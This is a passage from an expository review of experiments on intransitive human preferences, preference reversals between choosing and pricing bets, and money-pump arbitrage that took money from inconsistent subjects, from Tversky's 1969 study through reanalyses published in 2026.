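# Intransitive human preferences and experimental money pumps: the evidence

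## Tversky's 1969 experiments and the dispute over what they showed

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer x to y and y to z, they also prefer x to z. Nearly all theories of choice in economics and psychology assume transitivity. The assumption lets a theorist give every option a number, called its utility, and treat people as picking the option with the higher number. The ordering of numbers is transitive, so preferences that follow it must be too. A preference cycle (x over y, y over z, z over x) violates transitivity, so no set of utilities fits it.

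The standard argument against having such preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable by the person's own stated preferences, that returns them to where they began with less money. Suppose a woman prefers a pear to an apple, an orange to a pear, and an apple to an orange. She starts with an apple and ten dollars. Since she prefers the pear, she should be willing to pay, say, ten cents to swap the apple for it. She pays another ten cents to swap the pear for an orange, and ten more to swap the orange for an apple. She now has her apple back and $9.70. Her preferences haven't changed, so a trader can offer the same three swaps again, and after thirty rounds she has the apple and one dollar.

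The argument assumes that she never looks ahead when she accepts a trade. Later experimenters carried out trades of this kind, but someone first had to find people with cyclic preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1969) investigated whether he could construct options over which some people would reliably cycle in a direction he had predicted, rather than whether people's preferences are transitive in general.

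### Building options that produce cycles

People who face the same choice twice do not always choose the same way, so one observed cycle proves little, because a single slip can create one. Tversky therefore defined preference by frequency, so that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Transitivity then becomes weak stochastic transitivity, which requires that a person who prefers x to y and y to z in this sense also prefers x to z. Several experimenters had tested this condition in the 1950s and early 1960s without finding a significant violation. Tversky thought they had lacked a theory of where to look for one.

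Tversky's own theory was that people follow a rule called the lexicographic semiorder. They choose by the main attribute when the difference on it is large enough to matter, and otherwise by a second attribute. His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but who knows that IQ scores are unreliable and so ignores gaps of, say, three points or less. Applicants x, y and z have IQs of 120, 123 and 126, and six, four and two years of experience. The employer takes x over y, and y over z, because the IQ gap in each pair is too small to count and the first applicant has more experience. But x and z are six points apart, so the employer goes by IQ and takes z over x, completing a cycle of choices that each look sensible.

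Each of Tversky's five gambles offered some chance of a payoff and otherwise nothing. At each step from a to e, the payoff fell by 25 cents and the chance of winning rose slightly. The cards printed the payoff as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge and expected values impossible to calculate exactly. The right-hand columns give the choices of one student, Subject 1.

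| Gamble | Chance | Payoff | Expected value | Chosen over b | Over c | Over d | Over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 | | | 80% | 60% |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 | | | | 85% |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 | | | | |

Tversky tested eighteen Harvard undergraduates in a preliminary session and kept the eight who preferred the higher payoff in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but preferred e to a. These eight returned once a week for five weeks, and by the end each had chosen between every pair 20 times, with other gambles mixed in to make earlier answers harder to remember. Their only pay for each session was the outcome of one gamble they had chosen during it.

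Subject 1 did almost exactly what the rule predicts. This student chose the higher payoff 75 to 85% of the time between neighbouring gambles and 60 to 70% of the time between gambles two steps apart. At three steps the student chose the lower payoff more often, and at the full distance chose e over a 85% of the time. Subject 1 therefore preferred a to c, c to e, and e to a in a majority of choices. Six of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity in their raw percentages, and Tversky's significance test rejected it at the .05 level for five. All the violations ran in the predicted direction, which matters more than their number, because random choices would have produced cycles in both directions.

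The effect depended a good deal on the spacing of the gambles. Tversky applied his screening criterion to 36 other students, in one session each. Thirteen met it with the original gambles, six when he doubled the steps in probability, and eight when he cut the payoff steps to ten cents.

In a second experiment, 36 students chose between hypothetical college applicants scored on intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky selected the 15 students whose early choices fitted the semiorder and built new profiles around the threshold each seemed to use. About 31% of the triples in their choices were intransitive. The expected rate was 20% under weak stochastic transitivity and 30% under the semiorder.

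He also proved a more general result about people who compare options attribute by attribute. In his additive difference model, a person decides how much the gap on price counts for, does the same for quality and any other attributes, and adds up the results. With three or more attributes, this method is transitive only if every gap counts in strict proportion to its size, so that twice the gap always carries twice the weight. If small gaps on even one attribute count for less than their share, the person's preferences must form a cycle over some possible set of options. (With two attributes the condition is looser, requiring only that the two ways of turning gaps into weight be the same apart from a change of units.) The semiorder is the extreme case, where small gaps count for nothing, but the theorem also covers people who use all the information in front of them.

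After the first experiment, the students were almost certain that their choices had been transitive. After the second, a few emphatically denied that their choices could have been intransitive and asked to see the record. One student, shown his own cycles, said he must have made a mistake. When Tversky's rule was explained to him, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices".

Tversky had some sympathy with that. He accepted the money pump argument and called transitivity one of the most compelling principles of rational behaviour, but he doubted that his subjects were irrational. Comparing complicated options takes effort, and a rough rule that is nearly always right may be worth its occasional failures. People who use one assume, he wrote, that "the world is not designed to take advantage of our approximation methods". His experiments were designed to take advantage of them, and some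 salesrooms may be too. He describes a car buyer who starts with a $2,089 model and agrees to one cheap accessory after another until the price reaches $2,593. The buyer would then rather have the plain car than pay $504 for the extras.

### Transitive orders that change

Tversky inferred intransitive preferences from violations of weak stochastic transitivity, but a person whose preferences are always transitive can also produce these violations if their ranking changes from day to day. For example, a person might rank three options, from best to worst, as abc on a third of days, bca on a third, and cab on a third. They would choose a over b two-thirds of the time (abc and cab), b over c two-thirds of the time (abc and bca), and c over a two-thirds of the time (bca and cab). These majority choices form a cycle, which violates weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's ranking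 is transitive every day.

In 2011 Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober built their case against Tversky on this point in *Transitivity of Preferences*. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's voting paradox, in which three voters with consistent rankings produce a circular majority, except that the voters are replaced by one person at different times. They give the example of an academic who always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest to that day's classroom. Pooling choices from different people can create the same problem. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, reanalysed pooled data from two experiments, on snack foods and on judgments of image similarity, and found that differences between people explained the apparent failures of stochastic transitivity well.

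A better test has to allow for changing orders. Write P(x,y) for the probability that a person chooses x over y. If every choice comes from some transitive order, then for any three options

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle inequality. In a single order, each statement counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The left side could exceed 1 only if x ranked above y and y above z but x did not rank above z, which no transitive order allows. The average over many orders therefore cannot exceed 1 either. The converse also holds for up to five options. If people must choose one option from every pair and all the triangle inequalities hold, some mixture of strict rankings fits the probabilities exactly.

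The person with three rotating orders just passes this test, because 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. But the test is sometimes stricter than weak stochastic transitivity. Someone who chooses a over b 90% of the time, b over c 90% and a over c 70% satisfies weak stochastic transitivity but fails this test, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

Subject 1 also breaks six of the twenty triangle inequalities. For gambles a, c and e, the sum is 0.70 + 0.60 − 0.15 = 1.15, which is above the limit of 1. But with 20 choices per pair, the standard error of that sum is about 0.17, so chance alone could easily produce the excess. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the inequalities together, they got a p value of .34 for Subject 1. Six of the eight students broke at least one inequality, but only Subject 3 did so clearly (p = .01), with Subject 6 on the borderline (p = .05), even though Tversky had picked all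 eight for their apparent tendency to cycle.

Tversky's original significance test had a separate flaw, because it used a chi-square distribution that does not apply when the hypothesis consists of inequalities. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne corrected for this and found a significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in only one of the eight students. Their correction was too conservative. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, used a more accurate method and found significant violations in three students (Subjects 1, 3 and 6).

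Regenwetter and colleagues also reran the experiment without any screening. Eighteen students at the University of Illinois made 20 choices for every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's own with payoffs in 2007 dollars, a set with equal expected values, and a set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Of the resulting 54 sets of choices, two violated the triangle inequalities significantly at the .05 level, both from the same person. Chance alone would produce between two and three such violations.

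This is good evidence that cycles are not ubiquitous, but the triangle inequality can miss them. Someone whose preferences cycle in one direction half the time and in the other direction the rest of the time chooses each option in a pair with probability 0.5. The sum is then 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is below the inequality's limit of 1.

### Separating slips from true cycles

Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007), in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, had already objected that the triangle inequality lumps different response patterns together. They instead looked at whole patterns and at who repeated them. They assumed that each person has one true preference for each pair and answers wrongly with some probability e. Two answers to the same question then disagree with probability 2e(1 − e), so if 32% of people switch, the error rate is 20%. Once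 the error rates are known, researchers can estimate how many people cycle by accident and how many truly do.

They gave Tversky's gambles to 417 students, presenting each pair twice and writing the probabilities as numbers. On gambles a, c and e, only five students showed the cycle Tversky had predicted both times, and five others showed the reverse cycle both times. The model's estimate of true intransitivity was about 5%. Among 327 students who saw prizes a hundred times larger, the estimate was about 1%. Most students in both groups preferred the gamble with the better chance of winning.

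Because Tversky had shown probabilities as discs, Birnbaum and Gutierrez also tested pie charts. With pie charts and no numbers, the estimated share of intransitive participants rose to 5.8%, and they could reject the hypothesis that nobody was intransitive. With both pie charts and numbers, the estimate was between 1 and 2%. They suspect an illusion in which people treat two slices that differ by 1/24 as equal because they look the same. This cannot fully explain Tversky's results, because 17% of their students in the charts-only condition met his screening criterion, compared with 36% of the unscreened students he had tested. Birnbaum and Gutierrez could not fully account for the gap.

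Regenwetter and colleagues treat all inconsistency in a person's choices as real changes of preference, while Birnbaum and Gutierrez treat it all as errors around a fixed preference. Neither can be quite right, so it is somewhat reassuring that both found few cycles with Tversky's gambles.

### Evidence that some cycles are real

By the 2010s many researchers regarded true cycles as extremely rare, including those that regret theory predicts. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, suspected that experimenters had been using the wrong gambles. They started from the Steinhaus-Trybula paradox. Suppose portfolio A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A pays more than B with probability 2/3, B pays more than C with probability 2/3, and C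 pays more than A with probability 5/9. Someone who cares only about getting the larger of two sums should therefore prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

They used this as a guide to build eleven triples of lotteries, and had 100 students at the University of Warwick choose between the lotteries in every pair twice. In the triple that stood out, lottery X paid £15 with probability 2/3 and otherwise £3, Y paid £10 for certain, and Z paid £27 with probability 1/3 and otherwise £5. For this triple, 59% of the students made choices that formed a cycle in the first round and 60% did in the second, and 26% gave the same cycle both times. Oddly, the most common cycle (Y over X, Z over Y, X over Z) ran in the opposite direction to the one in the paradox.

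Changes in a person's preference order cannot explain this result. If a person draws a new transitive order for every choice, cycles can appear at most 8/27 of the time, or about 30%. Random errors around a fixed transitive order produce cycles at most 25% of the time. But this was one triple out of eleven. In the other ten, cycles made up between 4 and 35% of responses, and Butler and Pogrebna acknowledge that they partly guessed when choosing the amounts. Their result is fairly convincing evidence that intransitive preferences exist, since the first triple's cycle rate hardly changed between rounds.

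Ranyard and colleagues found new support for Tversky's own result by fitting simple versions of the additive difference model to his data and to four replications. In their main version, the tendency to choose the higher payoff weakens steadily as the gambles move further apart, and two numbers describe each person. For Subject 1, the model gives choice rates for the higher payoff of 82, 64, 40 and 20% at one, two, three and four steps, compared with averages of 81, 65, 43 and 15% in the data. A Bayesian comparison favours this model over an unrestricted mixture of transitive orders by a factor of more than ten thousand, even though Subject 1's choices had passed the triangle inequality test with a p value of .34. The two results are compatible because the p value means only that some mixture of orders could have produced the data, and a mixture can produce a great many other patterns too.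 Bayesian comparison favours models that correctly predict a narrow range of outcomes, so part of that factor reflects how many patterns the mixture allows.

Across the five experiments, a difference model that violates both weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality was the best-supported account for 26 of 116 people. The 116 include a different 26 whom the experimenters had screened out, leaving no data to fit. Screening does not explain the result, since the figure was 19 out of 59 in two replications that analysed everyone who took part. In the data of Regenwetter and colleagues, it was none out of 18. Estimates of how many people truly have cyclic preferences over Tversky's gambles run from 1% to about a third, depending on the display, the sample and the statistical model, and reanalysing the old data seems unlikely to narrow that range much further.

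All these experimenters chose options that they hoped would produce intransitive choices. Amster, Akirav and colleagues (2025), in *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?*, instead studied how Israeli adults judge public budgets that differ from their ideal. One of their polls happened to include four groups of three budgets, and participants compared every pair in each group once. Of 76 participants, 69 were transitive in all four groups; someone choosing at random would be transitive in all four about 32% of the time. The cycles resemble those found in the laboratory. One participant, dividing 100 points among three areas of spending, chose 25-50-25 over 42-32-26, then 42-32-26 over 25-32-43, and then 25-32-43 over 25-50-25. Participants made each choice only once and could not express indifference, so some of the seven who cycled may just have made a mistake, and 9% is probably an overestimate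 of true cycles over these budgets.

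## Preference reversals: choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Experimenters who looked for cycles over Tversky's gambles mostly found few. Inconsistencies between choices and prices are much easier to produce, and they need only two gambles. Several experiments have included this pair:

- The P bet gives a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1.
- The $ bet gives an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50.

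The P bet offers a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and a 1/36 chance of losing $1, while the $ bet offers an 11/36 chance of winning $16 and a 25/36 chance of losing $1.50. On average they pay almost the same, about $3.86 for the P bet and $3.85 for the $ bet. Many people choose the P bet but put a higher price on the $ bet, which is the standard preference reversal. The opposite reversal (choosing the $ bet and pricing the P bet higher) is much rarer.

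Theories of rational choice assume procedure invariance, meaning that a person's preference between two bets is the same whether an experimenter asks them to choose one or to price each. A reversal suggests either that this assumption is false or that the person's preferences are cyclic.

### How to elicit an honest price

Sellers have a reason to ask for more than their true minimum, since a high demand may bring a better offer. Most experimenters remove this reason with a procedure that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964. The subject owns a bet and states the lowest price they would sell it for. The experimenter then draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the stated price, the subject sells the bet for the amount of the offer, not the stated price. If the offer is lower, the subject keeps the bet and plays it.

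Suppose the $ bet is worth $4 to a woman. If she states $6 and the offer is $5, she keeps a bet worth $4 when she could have had $5. If she states $3 and the offer is $3.50, she sells a bet worth $4 for $3.50. Her stated price determines which offers she accepts but not the amount offered, so she can't do better than to state $4.

This argument relies on the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which mixing two options with the same chance of something else doesn't change which one a person prefers. *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes a counterexample that Karni and Safra constructed in 1987, in which a person has transitive preferences but violates the axiom. This person values the P bet above at $3.065 and the $ bet at $3.038, but their best strategy is to state a price of $3.43 for the P bet and $4.33 for the $ bet, so an experimenter would record a reversal.

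### The first experiments

By 1968 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had noticed that people's choices between bets depend mostly on the probabilities, and their prices mostly on the amounts to win. In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), they built pairs of bets to exploit this difference. In their first experiment, 173 students chose from twelve pairs and later stated a selling price for each bet, with no money at stake. The published results cover six of these pairs, which had no bets in common. In those six, 127 of the students put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. They said their preferences were just as strong when they reversed as when they were consistent, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

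In their second experiment, subjects gave buying prices instead of selling prices and reversed less often. Selling prices for the $ bets had averaged $3.56 above expected value, whereas buying prices averaged four cents below it. In the third experiment, 14 students played the bets on a roulette wheel for points that converted into money. They answered every question three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third time. Eleven still reversed at least once. When Lichtenstein and Slovic pointed out the inconsistency, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed only after hearing how a money pump would take their points, and two refused to change.

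In 1973 Lichtenstein and Slovic replicated the result with gamblers betting their own money in a Las Vegas casino. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott still doubted it, and in 1979 they reported experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' work as applied to economics". They paid one group a fixed $7. The other group played for real money, with one randomly drawn decision counting at the end so that earlier winnings could not affect later answers. The fixed-fee group reversed 56% of their choices of the P bet, and the real-money group reversed 70%. Grether and Plott also asked for the sum that would be exactly as good as the bet, in case the word "sell" had prompted people to haggle out of habit. Reversals were about as frequent with this wording, and the two economists concluded that the phenomenon was real.

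| Experiment | Standard reversals | Opposite reversals |
|---|---|---|
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary selling prices | 42.5% | 3.1% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, imaginary buying prices | 27.1% | 12.7% |
| Lichtenstein and Slovic, real payoffs, selling prices | 32.1% | 4.8% |
| Grether and Plott, no incentives | 29.0% | 5.7% |
| Grether and Plott, real incentives | 26.4% | 8.4% |

These figures are shares of all pairs judged, and on this measure incentives made standard reversals slightly less common. Braga points out that the rise from 56 to 70% came from a smaller denominator, because subjects chose the P bet 36% of the time with incentives and 49% without them.

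The incentives were also weak. Harrison calculated in 1994 that inconsistency cost subjects in such experiments only about 0.6 cents per decision. Braga argues that this is probably a minimum, because Harrison seems to have valued the $ bet at the person's price for the P bet, and the $ bet may be worth less.

### Could random errors explain reversals?

People who sometimes make mistakes will produce both kinds of reversal, so a high total proves little. What needs explaining is why one kind is so much more common. Lichtenstein and Slovic tested whether errors alone could produce this asymmetry. Suppose a share p of people truly prefer the P bet, and people give the wrong answer with probability r when choosing and s when pricing. A standard reversal occurs when someone who prefers the P bet errs only in pricing, or someone who prefers the $ bet errs only in choosing. Therefore

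standard reversals = p(1 − r)s + (1 − p)r(1 − s)

opposite reversals = (1 − p)(1 − r)s + pr(1 − s)

and the first minus the second is (1 − 2p)(r − s). The two kinds are equally common if half of people prefer each bet, or if choices and prices are equally prone to error. Otherwise errors alone can produce an asymmetry. But they can't produce the one in Lichtenstein and Slovic's data, because p(1 − p) would have to be about 0.27 or more in each experiment, and its maximum is 0.25.

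Preference reversals may be random errors around stable preferences when people have a monetary incentive to answer truthfully. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz (2010), in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing experiments and concluded that, with such incentives, this model fits the data as well as any model could. For example, the model's equations reproduce the results of Grether and Plott's group with incentives if 12% of people truly prefer the P bet, 32% of choices are wrong and 8% of prices are wrong. No error rates between 0% and 100% reproduce the results of the unpaid group.

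A perfect fit is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model has three adjustable numbers and the data contain only three independent percentages. This fit also implies that about three-quarters of the choices of the P bet were mistakes. If so, people who face the same choice again should often switch to the $ bet.

### Is a reversal a preference cycle?

Suppose a man chooses the P bet over the $ bet, but prices the $ bet at $5 and the P bet at $3. If his prices reveal his preferences, he prefers the $ bet to $4 and $4 to the P bet. Those preferences form a cycle with his choice of the P bet over the $ bet. But he may not choose according to his prices when someone offers him $4.

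Amos Tversky, Paul Slovic and Daniel Kahneman tested this in 1990. For each pair of bets, they fixed a sum of money X in advance and had people choose between the two bets, and between X and each bet. In 620 standard reversals, X lay between the person's two prices, so the choices involving X showed what had caused the reversal.

| Choice between the $ bet and X | Choice between the P bet and X | Diagnosis | Share |
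|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | X | Intransitive preferences | 10.0% |
| X | X | $ bet overpriced | 65.5% |
| $ bet | P bet | P bet underpriced | 6.1% |
| X | P bet | Both bets mispriced | 18.4% |

So in 90% of these reversals, the person's choices were transitive and at least one price was inconsistent with them. Karni and Safra's objection does not apply, because the experimenters paid subjects without using random offers, by letting them play either the bet they had chosen or the bet they had priced higher.

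Loomes and Pogrebna (2017), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, see two weaknesses in this test. Only the order of the two prices affected the payment, so people had no incentive to get the amounts right. And a single value of X can miss a cycle. For example, someone might prefer the P bet to the $ bet, but swap the P bet for any sum above $6 and the $ bet only for sums above $7. An offer of $6.50 would reveal the cycle. But if this person prices the P bet at $9 and the $ bet at $18, and X is $12, they take the $12 both times, and the reversal counts as overpricing alone.

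### Why people overprice the $ bet

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price a bet by starting from the amount to win and adjusting it downwards, but not by enough. The $ bet's $16 needs far more adjustment than the P bet's $4, which people are almost certain to win. One student who had overpriced a $ bet said he had looked at the odds when choosing but at the points when bidding, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem".

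Psychologists later generalised this into the scale compatibility hypothesis, which holds that an attribute counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Dollar payoffs should therefore count for more when people price a bet in dollars than when they choose between bets, and asking for the answer in another unit should reduce reversals. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (2015) reports fewer reversals when people valued bets by stating an equivalent probability of winning instead of a sum of money. A model of random variation in choice could account for the reversals that remained.

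Scale compatibility can't be the whole explanation, though. In 1993 Fischer and Hawkins offered people hypothetical prizes that combined cash with paid holiday. People favoured the prize with more cash more often when they chose between prizes than when they stated each prize's cash equivalent, which is the opposite of what scale compatibility predicts.

An alternative explanation is that people tend to choose the option that is better on the most important attribute, because that gives them an easy reason for their choice. In 1988 Tversky and two colleagues described two Israeli road safety programmes. One would cut annual deaths from 600 to 500 for $55 million, and the other would cut them to 570 for $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing cost to make the programmes equally attractive, and only 4% of their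 answers implied that preference. If people regard the chance of winning as the most important feature of a bet, the same tendency would make them more likely to choose the P bet.

### Cycles in choices alone

Some of Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman's 10% may be real cycles, and regret theory predicts which way they should run. It assumes that people compare what they would get with what they would have got from the other option, and that they give large differences disproportionate weight. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, tested the theory with sets of three options like this one, where a single draw decides what every option pays.

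| Option | 40% chance | 30% chance | 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $ bet | £10 | £3 | £3 |
| P bet | £7.50 | £7.50 | £1 |
| Sure sum | £5 | £5 | £5 |

Suppose a person squares each difference in payoff and weights it by its probability. The P bet then scores 0.3 × 4.5² ≈ 6.1 against the $ bet's 0.4 × 2.5² + 0.3 × 2² = 3.7, so the person chooses the P bet. The $ bet beats the sure sum by 10 to 2.4, and the sure sum beats the P bet by 4.8 to 4.4. This cycle would produce a standard reversal. Of the 100 people who saw these options, 28 chose in this cycle and one chose in the opposite cycle.

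In the four experiments by Loomes and colleagues, 13.9% of 1,856 sets of three choices formed the cycle that regret theory predicts, and 2.9% formed the opposite cycle. Mispricing cannot explain these cycles because participants never stated a price.

How often the predicted cycles appeared depended on how the experimenters displayed the bets. Loomes and colleagues had used a grid, as in the table above, which makes it easy to compare payoffs draw by draw. When Starmer and Sugden showed each bet on its own strip in 1998, the predicted cycles became less common but still outnumbered the others. They argued that the display would not have this effect if the cycles were only noise around transitive preferences.

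But noise can produce very similar figures. Loomes and Pogrebna imagine people who are indifferent between the two bets, picking each half the time, and who pick the $ bet over a particular sure sum 27% of the time and the P bet over the same sum 7% of the time. They choose P over $, $ over the sum and the sum over P with probability 0.5 × 0.27 × 0.93, or 12.6%. The opposite cycle has probability 0.5 × 0.07 × 0.73, or 2.6%. These people satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, so the asymmetry in the choice experiments does not by itself prove that anyone's underlying preferences are cyclic.

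### Repeating the questions

To separate noise from preference, Loomes and Pogrebna asked 184 people at the University of Warwick the same questions many times. The $ bet gave a 25% chance of £50 and the P bet an 80% chance of £12. Participants chose between the two bets eight times. They also chose between each bet and every whole-pound sum from £4 to £11, four times for each pairing. From these choices, Loomes and Pogrebna estimated the sum at which each person would choose the bet half the time. Participants also valued each bet directly four times, under a procedure that used random offers to reward honest answers.

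When Loomes and Pogrebna inferred values from repeated choices, only 13 people reversed, 12 of them in the standard direction. When they used the medians of the direct valuations, 117 people made standard reversals and one made the opposite reversal. The $ bet was worth £6.55 on average by choice and £18.32 by direct valuation, well above its expected value of £12.50. The P bet was worth £8.18 by choice and £8.87 by direct valuation, so people overpriced it slightly, whereas Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman had found some underpricing.

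Of the 117 people with standard reversals, 102 had chosen the P bet all eight times, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such choices are mostly mistakes. The results are also hard to reconcile with regret theory, which implies that someone who prefers the P bet to the $ bet will not value the $ bet above the P bet's top prize. Yet 85 people valued the $ bet at more than £12 and still chose the P bet every time.

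People's valuations were also consistent. Those who put a high value on one $ bet tended to put a high value on a similar one (a rank correlation of 0.92), but these valuations were only weakly correlated with the values implied by their own choices (0.17).

Most recently, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) made a broader case for noise in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*. They point out that choices and prices can differ even when both reflect the same stable preference, if one is noisier. Someone who prefers the safer option might choose it 60% of the time but price it higher 90% of the time. They collected 323 earlier experiments and, even under their strictest assumptions about noise, could reject stable preferences in only 20% of them.

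That test compares percentages across whole groups and isn't very sensitive. O'Donoghue and colleagues used data that linked each person's choices to their valuations, and rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 sets of experiments. But choices were more cautious than valuations in about half of the sets and less cautious in the rest. The rejections depend on assuming that preferences and noise follow normal distributions.

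These results give good reason to doubt that people are always more cautious when choosing than when pricing, but they do less to explain away the classic reversal. Of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants, 94% valued the $ bet above the level their choices implied, whereas only about half would be expected to if valuations varied symmetrically around a stable value.

A person's choices can all be transitive even when their prices conflict with those choices. Someone may choose the P bet over £7.50, £7.50 over the $ bet, and the P bet over the $ bet, but price the P bet at £9 and the $ bet at £18. A trader who offers only those choices can't exploit this person, because the choices contain no cycle. But if the person has to trade at their stated prices, the trader can sell them the $ bet for £18, swap it for the P bet they prefer, and buy that back for £9, leaving them £9 poorer.

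## Experiments that took money from inconsistent subjects

An experimenter can take money in three trades from someone whose choices between bets are inconsistent with the prices they put on them. Suppose a subject with $7 chooses the P bet over the $ bet but prices the P bet at $3 and the $ bet at $5.

| Trade | Subject's cash | Subject's bet |
|---|---|---|
| Before trading | $7 | none |
| The experimenter sells the subject the $ bet for $5 | $2 | $ bet |
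| The subject swaps the $ bet for the P bet | $2 | P bet |
| The experimenter buys the P bet back for $3 | $5 | none |

The subject again holds no bet but has lost $2, the difference between the two prices. The experimenter can exploit the opposite reversal just as easily by selling the P bet first. Nobody plays either bet during the round, so the experimenter's profit is certain, which makes these trades a form of arbitrage.

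### What the trades require

Subjects in these experiments have to honour their answers. The experiments can therefore show how much money inconsistent answers cost, and whether people who have lost money this way answer differently next time. They can't show whether people would go through with a money pump voluntarily, because someone who could refuse a trade might stop on noticing that their cash was shrinking.

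The trades also use one stated price for both buying and selling, which can be unfair. In most preference reversal experiments, subjects state selling prices, and people often demand more for a bet they own than they would pay for it, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's subjects did with the $ bets.

Suppose a woman would sell the $ bet for at least $5 and the P bet for at least $3, but would pay at most $2 for the $ bet and $2.50 for the P bet. She chooses the P bet over the $ bet, and this choice agrees with her buying prices. If the experimenter asks for her selling prices and then makes her buy the $ bet for $5, she pays $3 more than she was willing to pay, because the experimenter used her selling price as a buying price.

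### A student who kept his answers

The same switch from selling to buying occurs in a half-hour interview that Sarah Lichtenstein recorded with a male student in May 1968, long before the experiments below. Decision Research's *Interview Conducted by Dr. Sarah Lichtenstein* is an excerpt from it, and Lichtenstein and Slovic (2006) printed a transcript in *The Construction of Preference*. The student had faced the usual pair of bets, with 100 points in place of each dollar. He had chosen the P bet all three times and had bid 400 points for it each time, but he had bid 500, 650 and 550 for the $ bet.

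In Lichtenstein and Slovic's transcript, the subject explains that he would have bid more for the P bet, but the most he could win from it was 400 points. He thought 550 was about right for the $ bet because he had roughly a one-third chance of winning its 1,600 points. He left out the 150 points he would probably lose, and the bet's expected value is only about 385 points.

Lichtenstein then talked him through a round of trades, though no points changed hands. He would pay 550 points for the $ bet, swap it for the P bet, and sell that back to her for 401 points, one more than he had asked. "I'm losing money," he said as soon as she proposed the swap. He accepted that the round would leave him 149 points down and that she could repeat it.

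The subject said he might change something, but he rejected each way of doing so. To become consistent by changing only his price for the $ bet, he would have had to lower it from 550 to 399, and he was unwilling to part with the bet for that. He also refused to switch his choice to the $ bet, because he would be happier with the P bet, which he called a sure winner. He had not changed any of his answers when Lichtenstein gave up.

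He had a point, though he seems stubborn. He described his bid as the price at which he would sell the bet, but Lichtenstein had him buy at that price. He did agree when she suggested that paying 550 would be reasonable. But if he would really have paid less than 400, his buying price was just far below his selling price, and he had no cycle to correct.

### One round for every reversal

In *Preference reversal and arbitrage*, Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) took real money from inconsistent subjects. Their subjects chose between the bets in six pairs and priced all twelve bets. For each pair on which a subject had reversed, the experimenters carried out one round of arbitrage, taking the money from the subject's $7 stake. They also played out one of the subject's decisions for real, so the bets themselves still mattered. The subject then repeated the whole procedure. Other subjects completed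 two runs without arbitrage, which shows how much people change through practice alone.

The experimenters did not warn anyone about a money pump. According to Braga, they told the arbitrage group only that the experimenter could make any transaction that agreed with the subjects' decisions.

To check whether the gap between buying and selling prices mattered, Berg and colleagues ran both treatments with two pricing procedures. One was the usual procedure, which tells people to state their lowest selling price even though they may have to buy at that price. The other avoided this conflict. The results were much the same, so the gap probably does not explain them. These are the combined figures:

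| | Reversals per subject, first run | Second run | Average size, first run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With arbitrage | 2.42 | 1.60 | $3.27 | $1.77 |
| Without arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 | $4.79 | $3.41 |

The size of a reversal is the gap between the two prices, which is also what one round costs the subject. These gaps were large for bets with expected values of $1 to $4, and far larger than the usual penalty for inconsistency. Harrison's calculations imply that in experiments without arbitrage, an inconsistent decision costs about 12 cents, even when it is the one that counts.

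Multiplying the number of reversals by their average size suggests that the experimenters took roughly $7.90 per subject in the first run, which is more than the $7 stake, and about $2.80 in the second. By the same calculation, a trader could have taken about $9.10 per subject from the group without arbitrage in the first run and $5.70 in the second. The amount at risk fell by 64% among people who had paid for their reversals and by 37% among those who had only practised.

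That suggests arbitrage had an effect, though a good part of the improvement would probably have happened without it. The arbitrage group cut its reversals by a third, but some of that fall may be regression to the mean, because the group started with more reversals than the other and the two were almost level in the second run. Even after losing money, the group still reversed on more than a quarter of the pairs.

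In the first run, before anyone had lost anything, the arbitrage group already made more reversals than the other group, but smaller ones. Braga suggests that some subjects in the arbitrage group priced the $ bets low because they were afraid of having to buy them. This could have produced many opposite reversals, which are usually small because people rarely put a high price on a P bet. The published data are not enough to determine whether this happened.

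Practice alone did not remove the usual pattern. Among subjects who used the ordinary pricing procedure without arbitrage, the share of P bet choices that conflicted with prices rose from 51% in the first run to 58% in the second. The share for $ bet choices fell from 24% to 16%.

### Repeating the trades until people stopped paying

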